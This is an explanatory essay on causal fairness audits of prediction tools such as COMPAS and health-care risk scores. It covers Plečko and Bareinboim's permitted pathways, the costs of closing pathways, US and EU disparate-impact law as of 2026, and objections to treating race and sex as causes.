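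The choice of permitted pathways would matter in Plečko and Bareinboim's second data set, the American Community Survey data on government employees' incomes. Women are x₀ and men are x₁. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are family status, education and details of the job. Plečko and Bareinboim again permitted only the confounders. Being male had a large direct effect on income, and an unconstrained predictor failed because it reproduced that effect. A predictor adjusted with fairadapt had no direct effect and passed. If the direct effect had been permitted, the unconstrained predictor would have passed on this pathway and the adjusted one would have failed.

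The indirect effects in the survey show the problem with testing only for violations. Sex had a statistically significant indirect effect on income but not on the unconstrained predictor, so the predictor passed on that pathway. Sex should have the same indirect effect on an accurate predictor as on income. Either this predictor missed part of the pattern or the estimate was too imprecise to detect the effect, and neither is a good reason to pass it.

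### Weak and strong business necessity

Algorithm 1 does not separate a score from the decision that someone makes with it. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim address this with the margin complement, the yes-or-no decision minus the score. They distinguish three rules for a pathway:

| Status of the pathway | Effect of X on the score | Effect of X on the margin complement |
|---|---|---|
| Not permitted | Zero | Zero |
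| Weak business necessity | Equal to the effect on the outcome | Zero |
| Strong business necessity | Equal to the effect on the outcome | Anything |

In the earlier hiring example, past hiring rates were 49% for women and 51% for men. Sex has a direct effect of two percentage points on the score, and hiring everyone who scores at least 0.5 adds another 98 points to the difference between men and women. Strong business necessity allows the company to hire all the men and none of the women, but weak business necessity does not, because it requires the decision to preserve the two-point difference without magnifying it.

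The company could satisfy the weak rule with a lottery that gives each woman a 49% chance of being hired and each man a 51% chance. Its decisions would then match past hiring decisions about 50% of the time, compared with 51% under the cut-off, so the lottery would lose almost no accuracy. The loss would be far greater if the scores were informative. A company that could identify applicants with a 90% chance of success would have to turn away a tenth of them at random.

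Plečko and Bareinboim re-examined the Broward County data with a cut-off of 50%, this time supposing a court permitted the indirect and spurious effects. The cut-off had a pronounced effect along all three pathways. Strong business necessity, unlike weak, would allow this on the two permitted pathways, so the court would have to specify which it meant. They found a similar pattern in intensive-care records from a Boston hospital when they simulated a rule that keeps the riskier half of patients in the most acute unit. The direct effect of race on the predicted risk reduced Black patients' chances of staying there, and the cut-off reduced them further.

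In their COMPAS analysis, Plečko and Bareinboim depart at one point from their matching rule, which requires the indirect effect to be equal for the score and for reoffending. They report that the effect was "lower" for the score and see no cause for concern, although the score should have failed under their definition. They seem to treat the outcome's effect as a ceiling, which is perhaps more sensible, since few people would object to a score that passes on less of a racial disparity than the law allows.

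### The cost of closing a pathway

A court deciding whether to permit a pathway may want to know how much accuracy would be lost without it. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, also by Plečko and Bareinboim, measures this as the increase in a predictor's average loss when the effect along that pathway must be zero. Effects along the pathways that are still permitted must match those for the outcome, as in Algorithm 1.

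The cost of closing one pathway depends on which others are already closed. Take the insurer's original model, Y = X + 1.5W + U_Y with W = 2X + U_W, and suppose the groups are equal in size and U_W has a variance of 1. Following the paper, we consider scores of the form aX + bW:

- Closing the direct path leaves the score 1.5W and raises the average squared error by 0.5. Closing the indirect path as well leaves a score of zero for everyone and adds another 9.75.
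- Closing the indirect path first leaves the score X and costs 6.75. Closing the direct path afterwards adds 3.5.

The loss increases by 10.25 in total in either order. (The formula printed in the paper would give 8.75, because it halves one of the terms.) Plečko and Bareinboim average each path's contribution over all the orders, which here attributes 2 to the direct path and 8.25 to the indirect one. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. They then divide each path's reduction in the group difference by its share of the increase in loss. Closing the direct path reduces the difference in average scores by 1, or 0.5 per unit of loss, and closing the indirect path reduces it by 3, or about 0.36 per unit.

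For real data, they train neural networks with a penalty for every effect that is not at its required value. They search for the smallest penalty at which tests on separate data no longer detect a violation. The results, averaged over the orders, differ between data sets:

| Data | Pathway | Accuracy lost, in points | Reduction in group difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | Direct | Negligible | Not stated |
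| | Indirect | 12 | 5 |
| | Spurious | 6 | 3 |
| Credit card default, by sex | Direct | Not distinguishable from 0 | Not distinguishable from 0 |
| | Indirect | 5 | 1.5 |
| | Spurious | Not distinguishable from 0 | Not distinguishable from 0 |

Accuracy means the same here as in the comparison of permitted sets. The reductions for COMPAS agree with the contributions of about five and three points in the earlier audit. In the census data, where the task was predicting salaries, closing the indirect path reduced accuracy the most, while closing the direct path reduced the difference between men and women the most per unit of accuracy lost.

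These ratios can inform a decision about the permitted set but do not determine it. In the credit example, closing the indirect path is the only change that would reduce the difference between the sexes. Plečko and Bareinboim nevertheless imagine the bank keeping that path open, on the advice of a regulatory consultant who considers customers' spending behaviour a legitimate basis for lending.

### Generated text

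*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) also uses permitted pathways, but without the matching test. Its system controls what a language model writes about people, such as fictional job applicants for testing software. The system draws each person's attributes from population data, after removing the effects that the user forbids but leaving permitted pathways intact, and instructs the model to write a story around them. Because the attributes come from real data, permitted effects should roughly resemble those in the population, but the system does not check that they do.

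One result suggests that it would be useful to check the permitted paths separately. In a simulated population, sex affected salary through education and employment, with a total indirect effect of 6.96 points on the chance of earning less than $50,000. The user permitted the paths through education and asked the system to remove the rest of the indirect effect. All the indirect paths in the simulation lower women's pay, so removing one should have reduced the total. When the system generated complete profiles, however, the remaining indirect effect averaged 7.26 points across four language models. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that their totals do not distinguish permitted effects from forbidden ones that remained. The excess may be estimation error, but confirming this would require a separate target for the permitted paths.

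### How the legal test differs

The procedure's terms come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination. Title VII prohibits disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which arises when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes one group. The Supreme Court recognised liability for disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress later codified it, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

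Under the statute as amended in 1991, a worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* misstates this last step as requiring the worker to prove that no less discriminatory practice exists.

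This test does not check whether the effect of race on a score equals its effect on job performance. Suppose an employer is allowed to consider education, and differences in education account for a five-point difference in job performance between two groups. One hiring score reproduces that five-point difference. Another, based on a work sample, is just as accurate but has only a three-point difference due to education. Algorithm 1 passes the five-point score and fails the three-point one. A court would be more likely to do the opposite, because the three-point score is the kind of alternative that can defeat a business necessity defence.

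A court assesses a practice in its setting, and could accept a criminal-record check for bank tellers but reject one for gardeners. The procedure, by contrast, requires the question of justification to be settled beforehand, and its basic form requires a single answer for all the mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the procedure extends to finer pathways, though a large diagram can have too many paths to test.

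A permitted set that includes the direct effect has no counterpart in Title VII, under which business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination. The 1991 amendments also prohibit employers from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race or sex, so an employer who used fairadapt to replace applicants' records according to their group could breach that rule while trying to pass the audit. Since Title VII governs employment, a failure under Algorithm 1 would not show that a criminal court's use of COMPAS violates it.

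### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise it, with the aim of ending such liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had requested the opinion. The Justice Department said in a press release that the EEOC's guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal hiring and promotion whatever their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate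 by race. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review.

The opinion does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that workers can still bring claims under Title VII and state law. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Justice Department's arguments to challenge the doctrine in court.

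Outside employment the retreat may have more effect, because the rules for recipients of federal funds under Title VI of the same Act rest on regulations that agencies can repeal. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department took a similar step in July, and will treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department issued its own final rule in 2026, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analyses. In consumer finance, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August,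 in line with other federal agencies (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

Federal regulators therefore offer an American designer less guidance on which pathways to permit than they did when Plečko and Bareinboim proposed the procedure. In private litigation and under state law, she must still justify a practice that produces a disparity.

European Union law has a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. As under the US test, courts consider whether the rule is justified and whether something less harmful would do, but they don't require equal effects across groups. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as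 part of a justification. Direct discrimination is harder to defend, even when it is accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference. An efficient predictor that used sex to price insurance would pass Algorithm 1 if every pathway were permitted, but an insurer in the EU could not lawfully use it.

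## Whether race or sex can have the effect the formula requires

The causal term, like every pathway that a court might permit or forbid, begins at X. It compares people's outcomes with the outcomes they would have had if their race or sex had been different. Some statisticians consider this comparison ill-defined, and some philosophers and legal scholars think it rests on a mistaken view of what race and sex are. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites Plečko and Bareinboim among the researchers whose fairness criteria rely on such a causal notion of discrimination. In *Fair Enough?* (2023), Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues list the use of human attributes as causes among ten open problems for people who build decision systems.

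### The case against treating race and sex as causes

Statisticians in the tradition of Donald Rubin and Paul Holland hold that a cause must be something that could happen to a person at a particular time without changing their past. Their slogan is "no causation without manipulation". In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains why race seems to fail this test. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wore white make-up to see how New York would treat him as a white man. The make-up changed only his appearance, but if he had been white from birth, his schooling, speech and humour would have been different too, and it is hard to say what would have stayed the same.

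The causal term requires holding something fixed when we change a defendant's group. In the toy model, this is his background factor U₁. If race has shaped every part of his life, it is unclear what U₁ describes.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks researchers can often get round the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but her main objection concerns what race is. On the constructivist view, which she says most academics accept, racial categories are products of slavery, colonisation and segregation, and consist of social relations rather than biological traits. An analyst who changes race and keeps everything else fixed can therefore change only its outward signs, such as skin colour. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) applies the same criticism to Pearl, who said the question in employment discrimination cases is what the employer would have done if the employee's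 race, and nothing else, had been different.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise the objection against causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Plečko and Bareinboim make this assumption in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, where mechanisms are "invariant unless explicitly intervened on".

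Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test the assumption on religion. Suppose a diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that all Catholics could start attending synagogue on Saturdays while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. This seems wrong because Mass and papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, much as hydrogen is part of water. They argue that sex works the same way. At Berkeley, men's tendency to apply to mathematics departments is part of the social meaning of being male, so it cannot also be an effect of being male.

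They add that sex would not matter morally if it were only a physical trait. An admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes is irrational, but we do not have laws against earlobe discrimination, because earlobes have no bearing on anyone's place in society. If we removed all the social consequences of sex to isolate its direct effect, sex would have no bearing on anyone's place in society either.

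*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) compares three views of race. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so a counterfactual has nothing to change. Constructivists define race by its social role, which an analyst cannot easily separate from the rest of a person's life. The third view, that race is a biological attribute, is the only one that fits the counterfactual easily, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider it scientifically outdated. They add that analysts must decide which facts about a person to hold fixed, and that different choices can make the same counterfactual true or false.

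The argument from modularity is a stronger objection to separating direct and indirect effects than to the causal term. To separate the effects of sex on admission, an analyst must imagine women who apply to departments as men do. The causal term combines both effects, so it does not require imagining such women. It also averages over changes to one person at a time, while the rest of society stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine a single Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, since one dissenter does not change what Catholicism means. But the causal term still depends on there being a fact about how a particular person would have fared in the other group, and the Murphy example gives reason to doubt that there is one.

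### Changing perceptions, signals or living conditions

One reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed and Kohler-Hausmann discusses at length, is to redefine X as the race that a decision-maker perceives. A prosecutor could read the same file while believing the defendant to be white or Black, so the change in X happens at a definite time and doesn't alter the defendant's past. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, describe this approach as the predominant view among researchers in causal inference.

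The causal term would then measure how much prosecutors' perceptions change their decisions about members of x₁ with a given score. The outcome would have to be a decision, such as whether to bring charges, because reoffending does not depend on one official's perception. The defendant's earlier convictions would become confounders instead of mediators, because the prosecutor's perception cannot affect them, and the two-term formula would no longer apply.

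Suppose a tool predicts charges from criminal records alone. Among defendants with a certain score, prosecutors charge 50% of x₁ and 40% of x₀. If they had believed that these x₁ defendants belonged to x₀, they would have charged 46% of them. The causal term is 50 − 46 = 4 points. The spurious term is zero because the prosecutors' perception does not affect anyone's score. The remaining 46 − 40 = 6 points are the confounding term, which reflects differences between the two groups' files.

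Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because people do not agree on what they perceive when they perceive race. Kohler-Hausmann adds that signs of race affect how people interpret everything else about a person. For example, a police officer may see a hooded top as threatening on a Black man and ordinary on a white one. A statistician could answer that the effect of perceived race varies with clothing, which the potential outcomes framework allows. That answer is enough to define the causal term, but it does not show that the officer responds to race "alone".

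Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing a signal of race instead of a perception. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, random assignment made the applicant's name independent of the rest of the application, so the two-term formula holds. If a tool predicted callbacks from everything except the name, the name could not change anyone's score, and the whole gap at each score would be causal. But the causal term would measure only the effect of names on callbacks, not any effect of race on applicants' education or experience. Names may also suggest social class, so their effect may not be due to race alone.

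Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they do so because most people believe that equally qualified applicants deserve equal treatment, not because the experiments isolate the effect of race.

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, see "no reasonable hypothetical interventions on race" itself. They prefer to ask how much of a racial inequality would remain if we changed conditions associated with race, such as the income of people's childhood family or neighbourhood. For the defendants who scored 7 in the opening example, this could mean giving members of x₁ the same range of childhood neighbourhoods as members of x₀. If their reoffending rate then fell from 40% to 34%, neighbourhoods would account for six points of the ten-point gap.

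The other four points would combine the effect of selection by the score with every difference between the groups that the change leaves in place, so they would not be the spurious term. The proof of the formula also fails, because it treats the actual outcomes of x₀ members as their potential outcomes under x₀, and this approach does not define potential outcomes for race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such comparisons can show whether a practice discriminates in the world as it is. The comparisons are still useful to a city that wants to know whether investing in poor neighbourhoods would reduce reoffending.

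For sex, one could instead imagine the change at conception. Which sex chromosome a child inherits is nearly random and unrelated to the parents' income or neighbourhood, so the assumption of no confounding is plausible. The causal term would then include everything that follows from being born male or female, from biology to discrimination. Race is not randomly assigned in this way, because it depends on who one's parents are.

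### What Plečko and Bareinboim assume

In their paper on predictive parity, Plečko and Bareinboim do not discuss whether race can be changed. They follow Pearl, who defines effects within a model, so a cause need not be something anyone could manipulate in practice. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes a disagreement about this in epidemiology. Some researchers reject race as a cause because nobody can manipulate it, while others defend a definition of causes that does not require intervention.

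Under Pearl's definition, the causal term has a precise value in any given model, and the theorem holds for every model that meets its conditions. The objection therefore challenges the claim that some such model describes race in Broward County, but it cannot refute the theorem.

Plečko and Bareinboim address history only in a footnote, where they call their model "non-committal" about the social processes that made race vary with age and sex in the data. This covers only the dashed arrow between race and the confounders. The arrows from race to criminal records and reoffending are still causal claims. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, they recommend building such models with social scientists and other experts. They also hope that causal language can give the different fields a common starting point, but Kohler-Hausmann objects to starting with causal language.

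Phenomenal World (2019) considers whether separating effects by pathway could meet her demand that researchers account for the real institutions of race. The method can capture discrimination that works through schools or policing, but it still begins by switching race between white and Black at the top of a causal diagram.

### Sorting variables into mediators and confounders

The role of each variable depends on when we imagine X changing. For a recidivism model, the possibilities include:

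| Variable | Race differs from birth | A prosecutor perceives a different race |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Confounder | Confounder |
| Neighbourhood at birth | Usually a confounder | Confounder |
| Neighbourhood as an adult | Mediator | Confounder |
| Prior arrests | Mediator | Confounder |

Neighbourhood is the hardest to classify. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip codes as an example of a confounder, but housing discrimination can affect where people live. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* suggests that the answer may depend on timing, since social position at birth reflects earlier history, while an adult's position may partly result from their race. It also cites Kaufman and Cooper, who argue that race is fixed before any social or economic status that researchers measure, which would make every such status a mediator.

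The choice between confounder and mediator can change the causal term from zero to the entire gap. In the earlier population, age produced a 12-point gap under a constant score. Suppose the variable is instead living in a heavily policed neighbourhood, as 60% of x₁ and 20% of x₀ do, and that half of defendants in these neighbourhoods are rearrested, compared with a fifth elsewhere. The whole gap is confounding if neighbourhood is a confounder, as age was, and causal if it is a mediator, even though the data are the same.

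A more accurate score doesn't settle the question. Suppose the tool gives 0.5 to people in heavily policed neighbourhoods and 0.2 to everyone else, which removes the gap. If neighbourhood is a confounder, the causal and spurious terms are both zero. If it is a mediator, only a third of the x₁ members who score 0.5 would live in a heavily policed neighbourhood if they were members of x₀, assuming that anyone who would live in one as a member of x₀ would also live in one as a member of x₁. Their rearrest rate would be 30% instead of 50%, so the causal term is 20 points and the spurious term is −20.

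The classification also affects an audit's verdict. The imagined court in the COMPAS example permitted differences due to confounders and forbade those due to mediators, so it would accept the 12-point difference in average scores under one classification and reject it under the other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object to both classifications. If heavy policing is part of what it means to be Black in a particular city, prior arrests are neither a cause nor an effect of race, and the standard fairness model has no category for them.

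### Outcomes as recorded

Courts observe rearrest instead of reoffending, so the causal term includes any effect of group membership on how readily police arrest people. A score that satisfies predictive parity reproduces that effect.

Suppose police catch three quarters of the offenders in x₁ and half of those in x₀, and group membership doesn't affect offending. An efficient predictor of rearrest gives a score of 0.3 to x₁ members with a 40% risk of offending and to x₀ members with a 60% risk. These x₁ members would have a 20% risk of rearrest if they were in x₀, so the causal term is 10 points and the spurious term is −10. The terms cancel, so the score has no gap for rearrest, but a court that used it to prevent crime would treat a 40% risk of offending in x₁ like a 60% risk in x₀.

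In health care, the error can be in the opposite direction. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a tool that the US health system applies to roughly 200 million people a year to identify patients who need extra care. The tool used predicted health-care costs as a measure of how sick patients were. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains that less money is generally spent on Black patients because of barriers to care and distrust of the health system. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the tool selected for extra care, and correcting the bias would have raised their share to 46.5%.

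A simplified version shows what happens to the two terms. Measure illness in units that cost $1,000 each to treat in x₀ but only $800 in x₁, because members of x₁ receive less care. Group membership has no effect on illness. An accurate prediction of $4,000 then goes to x₀ patients with four units of illness and x₁ patients with five:

| Outcome | Causal term | Spurious term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
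| Cost | −$1,000 | +$1,000 | 0 |
| Illness | 0 | +1 unit | +1 unit |

The x₁ patients would have cost $5,000 if they had been members of x₀, so the causal term for cost is −$1,000. The spurious term is +$1,000 because they are sicker than the x₀ patients with the same score. When the outcome is illness, there is no causal term to offset the difference in illness, so it appears as a gap.

Causal predictive parity does not solve the problem because it would require group membership to lower the score by as much as it lowers recorded costs. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that a system cannot rely purely on data "contaminated with unwanted bias", and that it is unclear what target should replace the recorded outcome. In medicine, an auditor can often compare the score with diagnoses or laboratory results. Offending is harder to check because most alternative records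 also depend on whom the police watch.

### What remains without a causal reading

Someone who accepts the objection can still measure the predictive-parity gap. They can also accept the proof that an efficient predictor has no gap, and that predictive parity conflicts with statistical parity, because neither result depends on a causal assumption. Measuring the gap in illness between Black and white patients with equal scores also requires no assumption about how a patient would have fared as a member of another race.

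Without the outcomes that members of x₁ would have had as members of x₀, the causal and spurious terms are undefined, because both depend on those outcomes. An efficient predictor still has no gap, but this can't be described as two large effects cancelling.

An auditor could replace the two terms with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, used only as a description. In the toy model with a direct effect, every flagged defendant has a conviction, so this method attributes the ten-point gap entirely to different reoffending rates among people with the same record. The causal decomposition split the same gap into 26 and −16 points. The descriptive figures are easier to defend, but they leave out effects through mediators.

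Even the observed gap depends on who recorded each person's race and when. Kohler-Hausmann cites work by Saperstein and Penner, who found that observers' racial classifications of Americans change over time. Low-status people become more likely to be classified as Black, and high-status people as white. If police record a defendant's race at a later arrest, the outcome may influence X, which the standard fairness model does not allow.
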